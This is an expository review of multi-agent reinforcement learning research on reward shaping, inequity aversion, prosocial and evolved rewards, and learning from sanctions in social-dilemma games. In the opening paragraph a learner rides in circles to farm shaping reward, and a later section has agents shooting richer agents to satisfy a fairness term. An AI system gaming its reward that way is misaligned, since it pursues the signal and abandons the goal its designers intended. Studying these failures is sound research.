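*Reward shaping* supplements the environment's reward with prompt extra rewards for progress. In one well-known case, a learner rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned instead to ride in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced such faults to a particular kind of extra reward and showed how to add rewards without changing what the agent should do.

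Their solution is *potential-based reward shaping*. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because all the potentials in between cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, every policy's return from the starting state changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The ranking of policies stays the same, so the best policy does too. An agent that rides in a circle gets back to where it started and has to repay what it gained on the way.

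*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward, any change of another form can make the agent's best policy a bad one for the original task, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Such a change may still not affect the best policy in a particular game, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterised all the changes that preserve optimal policies.

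Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner given potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose initial action-value estimates include the potentials. Such shaping therefore acts like advance information about which states are good or bad, which experience can later correct. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Ng and colleagues suggested using the states' true optimal values as the potential when they are known, and found that this made an agent in a grid world learn faster.

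The earlier example of the sole owner and the five sharers shows the difference between easing learning and changing the goal. Suppose the designer gives the healthy orchard a potential equal to the discounted value of the 3 later apples that would be lost by eating one now, and gives the damaged orchard a potential of zero. All amounts in the table are present values.

| Agent and signal | Reward now for eating | Later reward for sparing | Net gain from eating |
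|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, no extra reward | 1.00 | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| Owner, potential-based reward | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Sharer, no extra reward | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Sharer, potential-based reward | −0.10 | −0.88 | 0.78 |
| Sharer, fixed penalty of 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.02 |

For the owner, the potential moves the future loss to the moment of eating, so even a learner with no foresight can see that eating is a mistake. The sharer gets the same immediate signal, but it has to give the potential back when the group eats the 3 apples, and it receives only a fifth of them, so its best choice is still to eat. The sharer never gets the fixed penalty back, so that penalty does change its best choice.

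### Potential-based rewards in games

In a game, each player's best policy depends on what the others do, so the result has to concern *Nash equilibria*, sets of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based rewards leave the equilibria unchanged, even when the players' interests conflict, and that other extra rewards can change them in some games. *Agent-Temporal Credit Assignment for Optimal Policy Preservation in Sparse Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Devlin and Kudenko, among others, with extending the method to several agents in 2011.

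If the other players' policies stay fixed, a player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so potential-based rewards don't change its best response. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the result holds however many of the agents receive such rewards. *MARS-RA* (2026), which uses scores that the system updates as it learns, notes that the potentials can also change during training.

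Potential-based shaping can still change which equilibrium learners reach. In a Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and an immediate reward might lead learners to one instead of the other. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that shaping can therefore raise or lower performance, depending on the game and the potential. But if defection always earns an individual more, no potential can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

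### Why inequity aversion changes the goal

The guilt and envy terms aren't potential-based, even if the reward traces count as part of the state. Suppose an agent gets ahead, stays there for 100 steps and then lets the others catch up. A potential-based reward would penalize the agent when it got ahead, then offset that penalty as its lead disappeared. The guilt term penalizes the agent on every step that it is ahead and is never positive, so the total penalty depends on how long the agent was ahead and by how much.

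Hughes and colleagues' button games confirm that inequity aversion can change an agent's best policy. In one game, agents with guilt, an aversion to earning more than others, gave away their own apples. Better credit assignment can't explain this, because the game had no delayed harm for them to overlook.

The change of goal doesn't always favour cooperation. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, argue that when agents have unequal opportunities, a preference for equal rewards can encourage the poorer ones to defect. In one of their examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma, a prior conviction adds five years to one prisoner's sentence whatever happens. If both cooperate, that prisoner serves six years and the other one. If the prisoner with the conviction defects alone, the sentences are five years and three, which narrows the gap between them from five years to two.

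Defecting thus saves this prisoner one year and narrows the gap from five years to two. With an envy weight of $\alpha$, the gain from defecting rises from 1 to $1 + 3\alpha$, which is 16 at the weight of 5 that worked best in the 2018 experiments. Without the prior conviction, envy would add nothing to this gain. Demir and colleagues propose comparing each agent's trace with the range of its own past traces, so that a permanent disadvantage doesn't look like unfair treatment.

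### A reply on behalf of the early-warning claim

Hughes and colleagues could accept all of this and still defend much of their claim. They never said that inequity aversion leaves incentives unchanged. They argue that timing matters because a change in incentives has to reach the learner in a form it can use. The delay experiment supports this argument, unless discounting alone explains the result.

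They could also argue that a guilt penalty arriving a fixed time after an agent gets ahead should be easier to trace to its cause than apples that fail to grow, especially when four other agents are eating from the same orchard. If agents can't learn from the penalty, they are unlikely to learn from the missing apples. The selfish agents would then face a learning problem as well as a bad incentive. Correcting the incentive with a delayed reward, such as a share of the group's harvest at the end of the episode, might not help them.

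This is a good argument that the method works partly because its signal is prompt, but that is a narrower claim than that it "improves credit assignment". Guilty agents respond to an earlier signal that happens to favor the same behavior, without getting better at connecting eating or cleaning with its effects on the orchard. Hughes and colleagues write that inequity aversion "short-circuits" the need for long-term credit assignment, which describes the effect better than their title for the other conference did. Methods that redistribute an agent's existing return to the actions responsible for it come closer to improving credit assignment in the ordinary sense.

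### An experiment to separate the two readings

An experimenter could compare three kinds of group in Cleanup: selfish agents, guilty agents, and selfish agents with a potential-based version of guilt. For the last group, the potential could be −1.13 times the agent's average lead over those behind it. With the illustrative settings, an agent that was level with everyone and ate one apple would lose about 1.1 in reward at once. If nobody ate again, it would get back 0.05 on the next step and smaller amounts after that as its lead faded, until these discounted gains cancelled the loss. This signal would come even sooner than guilt's and would not change the equilibria. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* gives a general method for converting intrinsic rewards to this form. The designer would need to use the learner's discount factor and set the potential to zero at the end of each episode.

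If the potential-based signal produced lasting cooperation, selfish agents must already have had a cooperative equilibrium available and needed help finding it. If only ordinary guilt worked, the more likely explanation would be that guilt changes the agents' goal, although the experimenter should also try other potentials, such as one based on the cleanliness of the river.

The experimenter would have to continue training until the critics' forecasts were accurate and then check whether the agents still cooperated, because early cooperation could result from inaccurate forecasts. As the sharer in the table shows, a potential-based reward can make eating the apple look bad now but penalize the agent more later for sparing it. An agent that failed to foresee the later penalty would cooperate by mistake.

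A more direct test starts with a trained group of guilty agents. The experimenter fixes the policies of four of them, removes the guilt from the fifth and trains it with apples as the only reward. The experimenter repeats this for each agent from several starting policies. If a former cleaner learns to stay in the orchard and eats more apples, cleaning was against its selfish interest. If its best policy still includes cleaning, the original selfish agents may well have failed to learn a policy that would have earned them more apples. Comparing the apples eaten is essential because agents can also stop cooperating through faults in training, as Hao and colleagues found in their small version of Cleanup.

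The original delay test needs only a small correction. The experimenter would scale up each late penalty to offset discounting, multiplying one that arrives 100 steps late by 2.73. A learner with perfect foresight would then have the same incentive at every delay, as long as every penalty arrived before the episode ended. Any remaining loss of cooperation would come from the difficulty of learning from a late signal.

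## Group reward, weights on others' rewards, and evolved rewards

Inequity aversion penalizes gaps between agents' rewards. A designer can also add the other agents' rewards to each agent's own, so that each is trained to increase the others' rewards too. Giving every agent the whole group's reward removes the conflict of interest but makes it harder to tell which agent's actions produced the reward.

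### Pooled reward and lazy agents

The earlier apple example shows both effects. One of five sharers gained 0.78 by eating an apple, which left the group with 3 fewer apples about 100 steps later. With pooled reward, the sharer counts all 3 lost apples, so eating leaves it 0.10 worse off, the same loss as for the sole owner. The owner needed about 21,000 tries of each option to detect that difference, with noise only from its own returns. If the five agents' returns are independent and equally noisy, their sum has five times the variance, so a sharer would need about 104,000 tries of each option.

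Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe this as a problem of spurious rewards. An agent receives a reward for something a teammate did out of its sight, and its learning rule credits whatever the agent itself was doing.

They also describe the *lazy-agent problem*, in which one agent learns a useful policy and another then stops contributing because its attempts to learn would lower the team's reward. Their example is a two-player football team rewarded for goals. Suppose that each attack ends in one shot, and that the better player scores from 30 per cent of its shots and the beginner from 5 per cent. Each time the beginner shoots instead of passing, the team scores 0.25 fewer goals on average, so the beginner learns to pass.

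That may be a mistake in the long run. Suppose 1,000 practice shots would make the beginner as good as its teammate, and a team with two good strikers would score from 40 per cent of its attacks. The team would lose at most 250 goals during the practice and then score an extra 0.10 goals per attack, so it would make up the loss within 2,500 attacks. But the learning rule compares shooting with passing at the beginner's current skill. If the beginner earned reward only for its own goals, it would get 0.05 for shooting and nothing for passing, and would keep practising.

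Something similar could happen in Cleanup. Once one agent cleans the river well, a second agent that goes there to practise gives up apples and adds little. In Sunehag and colleagues' demonstration, however, a single central learner controlled both players. When discussing independent learners on a team reward, Sunehag and colleagues emphasized spurious rewards more.

Their remedy is to split the team's value estimate into one part for each agent:

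$$Q_{\text{team}} \approx Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + \dots$$

Here $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far and $a_i$ is its action. Training adjusts the sum to predict the team's return, but each term can use only one agent's observations and actions. In a game where two agents carried objects to a drop point, an agent's term rose just before that agent delivered an object, even though the reward went to the team and did not show which agent had delivered. *Diversity Through Exclusion (DTE)* (2023) describes the method as learning to assign credit for the group's return to individual agents.

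In seven two-player tasks, each run ten times, agents with a split estimate did much better than both independent learners trained on the team reward and a central learner. Laziness still appeared in the version of the delivery game with a single narrow corridor, until the agents also shared network weights. Splitting the estimate improves credit assignment in the ordinary sense, because it helps agents trace an outcome to whoever caused it. But it requires a single team return to split, so it can't resolve a conflict of interest by itself.

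Wei and colleagues tried pooled reward with pairs of agents in their harder version of Cleanup, a social dilemma. These pairs collected 0.18 apples per step, compared with 0.12 for selfish pairs. In each of the ten runs, one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. The selfish pairs had divided the work in the same way, so pooling the reward can't have caused the second agent's apparent laziness.

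### Why half a weight can beat a full one

In Guo and colleagues' Clean Up experiments, agents that gave others' rewards half the weight of their own earned almost twice as much as agents with pooled reward. The noise calculation suggests this is partly because, when an agent is learning to find and pick apples for itself, the others' rewards add noise and don't reflect how well it is doing. In a group of five, an agent with pooled reward needs five times as many tries as one that learns from its own reward alone. At half weight, the variance is $1 + 4 \times 0.5^2 = 2$ times that of the agent's own returns, so the agent needs only twice as many.

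A smaller weight also corrects less of the incentive to act selfishly. At half weight, the sharer in the apple example would still gain 0.34 by eating. The best weight therefore depends on how much a selfish act harms others and how much the agents still have to learn about earning their own rewards.

### Prosocial learners in Stag Hunts

Caring about others can also help when selfish agents already have a good equilibrium available. In a Stag Hunt, for example, doubts about the partner can keep two agents from hunting together. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether changing the reward of just one agent could help. That agent learns from

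$$U_i = (1-w)R_i + wR_j$$

where $R_i$ is its own reward, $R_j$ its partner's, and $w$ the weight on the partner. At $w = 0.5$ it counts both players equally.

In their analysis, each agent starts with some belief about how likely its partner is to hunt, chooses its best response, and then adjusts the belief towards what the partner did. Let $h$ be the payoff for hunting together, $g$ for hunting alone, $c$ for playing safe while the partner hunts, and $m$ for both playing safe. An agent hunts if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above

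$$p^* = \frac{(m-g) - w(c-g)}{h+m-g-c}$$

The earlier Stag Hunt had $h = 5$, $g = -5$ and $c = m = 2$, which gives a selfish agent a threshold of 0.70. With a weight of 0.5 on the partner's reward, the threshold falls to 0.35. Hunting alone becomes less bad for the prosocial agent because the partner's safe payoff counts towards its reward, and playing safe while the partner hunts becomes less attractive because the partner's loss counts too.

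If both agents start above their thresholds, they hunt and grow more confident. If both start below, they settle on playing safe. When only one starts above, the outcome depends on which agent's belief crosses its threshold first. The table shows how often each case arises in this game if every pair of starting beliefs is equally likely.

| Pair | Certain to hunt | Certain to play safe | Depends on the learning rule |
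|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 9% | 49% | 42% |
| One prosocial | 19.5% | 24.5% | 56% |
| Both prosocial | 42.25% | 12.25% | 45.5% |

Making one agent prosocial halves the share of starting points that are certain to end badly. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that increasing the weight either agent puts on the other's reward always enlarges the set of starting points that lead to hunting. Above a certain weight, hunting is the prosocial agent's best choice whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner will learn to hunt too.

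Once both agents are hunting, even a selfish one has no reason to stop. The preference has changed which equilibrium the agents reach, and a designer could in principle remove it later without losing cooperation. That isn't true in a Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 0 for being exploited), any weight above 0.25 makes cooperation the prosocial agent's best choice. But its selfish partner still earns more by defecting, so the prosocial agent ends up with 0. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge this risk and warn that including others' rewards adds variance and may slow learning.

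Results in larger groups were mixed. When five agents played Stag Hunts along the links of a network, making the central agent of a star prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would hunt. When every agent was linked to every other, a single prosocial agent had little effect. Coordination was hardest in a *weak-link game*, in which each agent's effort lowers its own reward but the benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. Even five prosocial agents did poorly there. An agent that raises its effort before the others do lowers its own reward and helps nobody, so giving weight to the others' rewards provides no incentive to go first.

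The researchers also built Stag Hunts as small grid games, where agents have to learn how to carry out a strategy as well as choose one. One of these games, Harvest, is unrelated to the commons dilemma of the same name. A young plant is worth 1 to whoever picks it, while a mature plant is worth 2 to both players, so each has to trust the other to wait. One prosocial agent helped in this game, because agents moving at random often pick mature plants and learn the value of waiting.

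Making agents prosocial helped little in the grid version of the Stag Hunt. The stag chases the nearest agent, so during early exploration that agent usually meets it alone and gets hurt. Even a prosocial agent then learns to avoid the stag. In a variant where the stag ran away instead, the agents never learned to hunt at all, because two untrained agents almost never stepped on it at the same moment. Prosocial preferences lower the confidence an agent needs before it will cooperate, but they don't produce the chance successes it needs to learn how.

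### Social value orientation in mixed and uniform groups

McKee and colleagues borrowed a different preference from social psychology. Each agent has a *social value orientation*, a target for how rewards should divide between itself and the rest of the group. They measure the actual division as an angle:

$$\theta_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\bar{r}_{-i}$ the average reward of the others, both smoothed over time. The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns the same as the others on average, and 90° if it earns nothing while they do. An agent earning three times the others' average is at 18°. The agent learns from

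$$u_i = r_i - k\,|\theta_i^* - \theta_i|$$

where $\theta_i^*$ is its target and $k$ sets the strength of the preference.

The angle depends only on proportions, so setting a target angle differs from putting a weight on others' rewards. An agent with a target of 45° gets no penalty whether everyone earns one apple or a hundred, but it loses reward if the others get ahead of it. A target of 45° is therefore closer to inequity aversion than to pooled reward, and it gives agents little reason to raise everyone's harvest together.

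The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play HarvestPatch or Cleanup. Agents in uniform populations all had the same target, while targets in mixed populations came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table shows average results for most of the populations. An equality of 1 means all agents earn the same reward.

| Population | Mean target | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
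|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of uniform altruists earned a high total reward, but a few agents collected most of it. An agent with a target of 90° best satisfies its preference when the others eat apples and it doesn't. Most agents did the work that kept the apples growing, while a minority specialized in eating them. McKee and colleagues regard this as a variant of the lazy-agent problem, since each agent learned to pursue only one part of its reward.

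They conclude that mixed populations learn more general policies. The median return, which a few agents with high returns can't inflate, was higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). But the uniform populations' figures average over targets of 0°, 45° and 90°, while the mixed populations' figures average over mean targets from 15° to 75°. The two kinds of population share a mean only at 45°, where the mixed ones did slightly better in HarvestPatch, by less than one standard deviation, and both kinds earned almost nothing in Cleanup.

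The strong Cleanup result at 75° might therefore come from the target rather than the mixture. At 75°, an agent's target is for the others to earn nearly four times as much as it does, so it can still eat, whereas an agent at 90° should ideally eat nothing. Testing a uniform population at 75° would settle whether the mixture matters. The mixed populations provide a partial test because some were more varied than others. In HarvestPatch, more variety was associated with a somewhat higher median return when the mean target was high ($p = 0.030$), but the corresponding effect in Cleanup was not significant ($p = 0.30$).

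The evidence that the targets shaped behaviour is stronger. In one successful mixed population for each game, agents with higher targets left more endangered apples alone, kept further away from other agents, and cleaned more of the river. They were also more likely to set off for the river while they could still see apples to eat.

### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues wanted agents to value both the size of the harvest and how evenly it was shared. For two agents, their utility is

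$$u = \left((1-w)\,R_{\text{own}}^{\,\rho} + w\,R_{\text{other}}^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $R_{\text{own}}$ and $R_{\text{other}}$ are the returns the two agents go on to earn. The weight $w$ controls altruism and the exponent $\rho$ controls fairness. With $\rho = 1$ the formula is a weighted average, and a lower $\rho$ makes unequal outcomes less attractive.

For Cleanup they settled on $w = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.2$. To an agent with these settings, splitting 10 apples evenly is worth 5, eating 8 and leaving 2 for its partner is worth only 3.2, and eating all 10 is worth 0.02. Eating 2 and leaving 8 is worth 5.5, slightly more than the even split, but leaving all 10 is worth only 1.7. So the agent has good reason to help its partner but little reason to give up eating altogether.

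Pairs of these agents collected 0.31 apples per step in the harder version of Cleanup, compared with 0.18 for pairs with pooled reward. Both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs, but together they cleaned only slightly more than the pairs with pooled reward, taking 0.30 cleaning actions per step instead of 0.28. A possible explanation for the larger harvest is that when one agent cleans all the time, the other can't pick apples as fast as two could.

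Pooled reward is the special case of this formula with $w = 0.5$ and $\rho = 1$, so the comparison is fairly direct. However, the researchers searched for the best $w$ and $\rho$, and the pooled agents had no equivalent settings to tune. When the researchers varied one setting at a time, more altruism led to more cleaning, up to a point. A stronger preference for fairness spread the cleaning more evenly but didn't increase the total.

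In Harvest, the same kind of agents collected 0.72 apples per step, compared with 0.58 for agents with pooled reward and 0.49 for selfish agents, though with only one random seed. Most of the gain seems to have come from altruism. In groups of five, changing $\rho$ from 1 to −1 made no clear difference, and even an extreme preference for fairness didn't completely prevent the harvest from falling later in training. Selfish agents in this game strip the orchard together and end up with equal shares, so a preference for fairness has little inequality to reduce. The combined preference also slowed learning in both games, as one would expect when an agent's reward signal includes its partner's rewards.

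### When agents have unequal opportunities

In all these tests, every agent had the same abilities and rewards. Demir and colleagues, who used a Prisoner's Dilemma to show how a preference for equality can encourage defection, also studied the problem in grid games. In one version of Harvest, an apple was worth 1.5 to five of the agents and 0.5 to the other five. The agents were deep Q-networks, and each result combined ten runs.

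With inequity aversion, the poorer agents stopped moving and left the apples to the richer ones. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty for falling behind. They used an envy weight of 3 and traces that kept about 89 per cent of their value per step. If everyone picked apples at the same rate, a poorer agent's envy penalty would be about 30 times its reward from apples.

But the size of the penalty doesn't explain why an agent would give up. When an agent is behind all five others, eating an apple also reduces its envy for many steps. With the same settings, the apple is worth about 7.6 to it instead of 0.5, so the agents that stood still were failing to learn behaviour that their own reward strongly favoured. Perhaps the effect of any one apple was hard to detect because the penalty was large, constantly present and mostly dependent on what the five other agents did.

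Social value orientation with a target of 45° failed in another way, because the learners did find a way to satisfy the preference but it harmed the group. Poorer and richer agents fired the beam equally often, but the richer ones spent more time out of the game. The researchers infer that the poorer agents were aiming at the richer ones, because removing a rich agent narrows the gap between them.

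The preferences also worked poorly in Coins, a game for two agents in which each coin belongs to one of them. In the unequal version, any coin is worth 1.5 to the richer agent and 0.5 to the poorer one. When an agent takes the other's coin, the owner loses 3 if it is the richer agent and 1 if it is the poorer one. If both agents take every coin they can and split them evenly, the average gain and average loss per coin are both 1, so the pair earns nothing. Selfish learners converged to this outcome. Inequity aversion produced some cooperation, and social value orientation produced hardly any.

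The researchers fixed these failures by comparing each agent's smoothed reward with its own past range, giving some agents stronger preferences than others, and letting agents estimate rewards from those they could see. The revised agents cooperated sooner in Coins and no longer targeted the richer agents in Harvest. The experiments introduced all three changes together, so they don't show how much the fairer comparison helped. The multipliers added for individual agents ranged from 1 to 13.5, which changed the strength of the preference as well as its target.

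### Evolving the reward

Designers can't easily predict which preference will suit a game, or how strong it should be. Wang and colleagues therefore let a form of evolution choose it. In their version of Cleanup and Harvest, each agent adds to its apples an intrinsic reward from a small neural network:

$$u_i = v^{\top}\sigma(W^{\top}f_i + b)$$

The list $f_i$ holds five numbers, one for how well each player is doing, with the agent's own always first. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, and $W$, $v$ and $b$ are the parameters that evolve. The network has only two hidden units, so it is barely more complicated than a formula with one term for envy and one for guilt.

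Training runs in two loops. In the fast loop, agents play episodes of 1,000 steps and learn by reinforcement from apples plus intrinsic reward, while the reward network stays fixed. In the slow loop, the system scores reward networks by their *fitness*, copies the fitter ones and makes small random changes to the copies. Fitness depends only on rewards from the game, averaged over many episodes, so a reward network becomes fitter only if its intrinsic reward leads agents to collect more apples.

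The researchers varied who played with whom. *Random matching* drew the five players in each episode at random from the population of 50. *Assortative matching* ranked agents by recent cooperation and grouped neighbours in the ranking, so cooperators mostly played with other cooperators. In Cleanup, the ranking was based on how much an agent cleaned. In Harvest, it was based on how far an agent's return fell below the group average, a rough measure because an agent that foraged badly would also rank as cooperative.

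They also compared individual and shared reward networks. An *individual* network belonged to one agent and evolved according to that agent's own return. A *shared* network served all five players in an episode and evolved according to the group's total return, while the policies still evolved according to individual returns. The results below are for networks that received backward-looking signals.

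| Matching | Reward network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
| Random | Individual | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| Assortative | None | No better than random matching |
| Assortative | Individual | Very high in both games |
| Random | Shared | As high as assortative matching with individual networks |

The shared networks also matched the hand-designed inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues. With individual networks and random matching, an agent whose reward network led it to clean would feed four free-riders, who would then be fitter than it, so selection favoured selfish networks. Sharing a network removes this disadvantage, because a network that makes all five players cooperate gets credit for the whole harvest.

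### Looking backward or forward

The numbers in $f_i$ came from one of two sources. The *backward-looking* version used smoothed traces of each player's past rewards, like the traces in inequity aversion. The *forward-looking* version used each player's value estimate, which predicts its future rewards from the game. One might expect forecasts to work better in an intertemporal dilemma, since they could reflect damage to the orchard before anyone's rewards fell.

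With shared reward networks, agents given forward-looking signals did better than agents with no reward network but generally earned less than those given backward-looking signals, and their training was less stable. Wang and colleagues think this is because forecasts become useful only after the agents have learned good value estimates, whereas past rewards are accurate from the first episode. An intrinsic reward based on bad forecasts has the same credit-assignment problem it is supposed to relieve. In Harvest, the forward-looking groups also fined one another more, which lowered their returns.

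Wei and colleagues criticized backward-looking preferences for relying on outcomes that may be due to luck, and their own forward-looking agents succeeded. But their formula used the rewards that agents actually went on to receive, which the learner can add up after the episode without any forecasts. So the weakness in the evolved version may come from its value estimates rather than from looking ahead itself.

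### Does evolution improve credit assignment?

Wang and colleagues suggest that evolution improves credit assignment between selfish acts and their delayed harm by turning the group's long-run success into a signal that individuals can learn from quickly. They didn't test this interpretation separately. The slow evolutionary loop does have an advantage when delays are long, because it scores a reward network on whole episodes without having to identify which action caused a loss.

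The assortative groups provide some support. An agent that cleans in one episode gets better partners in the next, but it can't learn about this benefit because its learning rule counts rewards only within an episode. Evolution can still select for cleaning, since fitness builds up over many episodes. Policies were also subject to selection, but assortative matching helped only when a reward network allowed evolution to change what agents found rewarding from moment to moment.

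The results for individual networks under random matching suggest otherwise. If selfish agents had failed in Cleanup only because they couldn't trace the benefits of cleaning, a network evolved for an agent's own return might have rewarded cleaning promptly. But agents with individual networks did no better than agents with no network. This isn't conclusive, because selection compares agents with one another, so cleaning could raise a cleaner's own return and still die out if it raised the free-riders' returns by more. Still, the result suggests that a faster signal was not enough, and that evolution also had to serve the group's interest.

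The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two hidden units had almost no influence, which the researchers interpret as a simple preference for seeing others rewarded. In Harvest, both units had large weights of opposite sign, perhaps because agents there also had to respond to others taking too much. Both evolved rewards change what an agent is trying to achieve. An experimenter could test how much evolution can do for credit assignment alone by restricting the evolved network to potential-based rewards, which leave the game's equilibria unchanged, and still selecting it for the group's return.

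## Berries with delayed harm: learning from other agents' sanctions

In Cleanup and Harvest, a prompt penalty for greed changes both the reward for greed and how soon an agent learns that it was a mistake. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) built a game that comes closer to separating these two effects. One kind of berry is poisonous, but the poison acts late and harms only the agent that ate the berry. An agent that understood the game would avoid the berry out of self-interest. The researchers wanted to explain why human societies enforce so many rules with no material purpose, such as dress codes, and their explanation depends on how agents learn from punishment.

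### A poison that nobody can see

Eight agents forage for 1,000 steps on a small map with berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, and berries grow back so quickly that agents hardly compete for them. Pink berries are poisonous. An agent that eats one still gets 4 points, but 100 steps later the poison takes effect, and each berry it eats from then on is worth only 1 point. Agents cannot see who is poisoned, even when they are poisoned themselves.

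Suppose an agent eats a berry every 5 steps. Poisoning then reduces its reward by 0.6 points per step. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a lasting loss of that size is worth about 22 points at the moment the agent eats the berry, far more than the 4 it gains. Even a poisoning that wore off would cancel the gain if it lasted about 20 steps.

Yet agents that had to learn from the poison alone never learned to avoid it, and the time they spent poisoned didn't fall during training. By the time the poison takes effect, the agent in this example has eaten about 20 other berries, any of which could have caused the poisoning. The lone harvester in the commons game coped with similarly long delays, but it could see its patch thinning out, so its value estimate could drop at once. A poisoned agent sees nothing unusual, so its critic would have to remember the pink berry to lower its value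 estimate.

The training set-up made this harder because the agents learned from stretches of experience 100 steps long, the same length as the poison's delay. Eating a pink berry and the resulting losses therefore fell in different stretches, and the learner could connect them only through the critic's estimates. With longer stretches or a faster poison, agents might have learned to avoid the berry on their own.

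### A punishment in place of the poison

Agents can also fire a beam at one another. Normally, the shooter loses 20 points for a hit and the target loses 35. In some populations, the researchers made the pink berry taboo. An agent that eats one is immediately marked with a colour change that the other agents can see but it can't. An agent that hits a marked one still loses 20 points but gains the 35 its target loses, so it ends up 15 points ahead. The hit also removes the mark. The group as a whole still loses 20 points from each hit on a marked agent.

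An agent that eats a poisonous pink berry can be punished long before the poison takes effect. If another agent shoots it 15 steps later, it has eaten only two or three other berries in the meantime. The punishment is also a single large loss, which is easier to notice than a fall in the value of every later berry, and it usually falls within the same stretch of training experience as the berry. The agent can therefore learn to avoid pink berries without discovering that they are poisonous, because eating them gets it shot.

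For this to work, other agents have to aim at the right targets. What discourages an agent from eating a pink berry is the difference between its chance of a hit when marked and when unmarked. Ignoring delay and the poison itself, the berry stops being worthwhile when

$$35\,(q_{\text{marked}} - q_{\text{unmarked}}) > 4$$

where each $q$ is a chance of being hit over the same period. A difference of about 11 percentage points is enough. But untrained agents fire at random, so the two chances are about equal and the hits carry almost no information about berries.

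Punishing well is a skill in its own right. An agent has to notice a neighbour's colour, chase it and line up the beam, all while giving up time it could spend eating. Until it can tell marked agents from unmarked ones, firing mostly loses points. If a share $m$ of the agents it hits are marked, an average hit earns it

$$15m - 20(1-m) = 35m - 20$$

which is positive only when $m$ is above 57 per cent. A beginner therefore has good reason to stop firing before it has learned when firing pays.

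The training curves follow this order. Agents first learned to stop hitting unmarked neighbours, most quickly where there were no taboos. Where there was a taboo, hits on marked agents then rose steeply. Agents began eating fewer taboo berries only after that, and hits on marked agents fell at the same time because there were fewer offenders to punish.

### Adding a pointless rule

In a third set of populations, a harmless berry was taboo as well. Eating it marked an agent in the same way, and hitting that agent earned the same 15 points. Köster and colleagues call this a "silly rule". Each population had 12 agents, 8 of which took part in each episode, and trained for about a billion steps.

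| Taboo berries | Populations | Time spent poisoned | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | Did not fall | Lowest once initial learning was over |
| Pink | 15 | Fell | Higher, even after the cost of punishing |
| Pink and one harmless | 15 | Fell faster and further | Highest in the middle of training |

The researchers divided training into ten periods and compared the groups with one taboo and two in each. The groups with two earned significantly more in the fourth ($p = 0.0005$), fifth ($p = 0.003$) and sixth ($p = 0.022$), although the sixth-period difference isn't significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The gap peaked in the fourth period at about 1.4 between-population standard deviations. It was temporary, as one would expect if the extra rule speeds up learning without improving what agents can eventually achieve.

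Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to practice. Chasing and hitting a marked agent is the same task whichever berry it ate, so punishing agents for eating the harmless berry also trains the punishers to enforce the important rule. Compliance doesn't transfer, because an agent has to learn each forbidden colour separately. The extra taboo also reduces the points agents lose while they are still hitting at random. If 20 per cent of an agent's random hits land on marked targets, it loses 13 points per hit on average. At 40 per cent, it loses 6 and has twice as many chances to discover that hitting marked agents earns points.

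The pointless rule also led agents to break taboos more often and punish one another more early in training, and the group lost 20 points each time an agent punished an offender. Later, agents gave up a harmless food, though this mattered little here because berries of other colours were plentiful. In a world with only three or four foods, the harm from an extra taboo might outweigh the benefit of the practice.

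To check the explanation, the researchers compared populations under the same rules. With one taboo, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth ($r = -0.79$). With two taboos, the relationship was weaker and not significant ($r = -0.39$, $p = 0.15$), perhaps because nearly all of these populations already punished a lot. The researchers also switched off learning and put copies of individual agents in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents from the two-taboo groups shot the marked agent sooner and were more reluctant to approach the pink berry.

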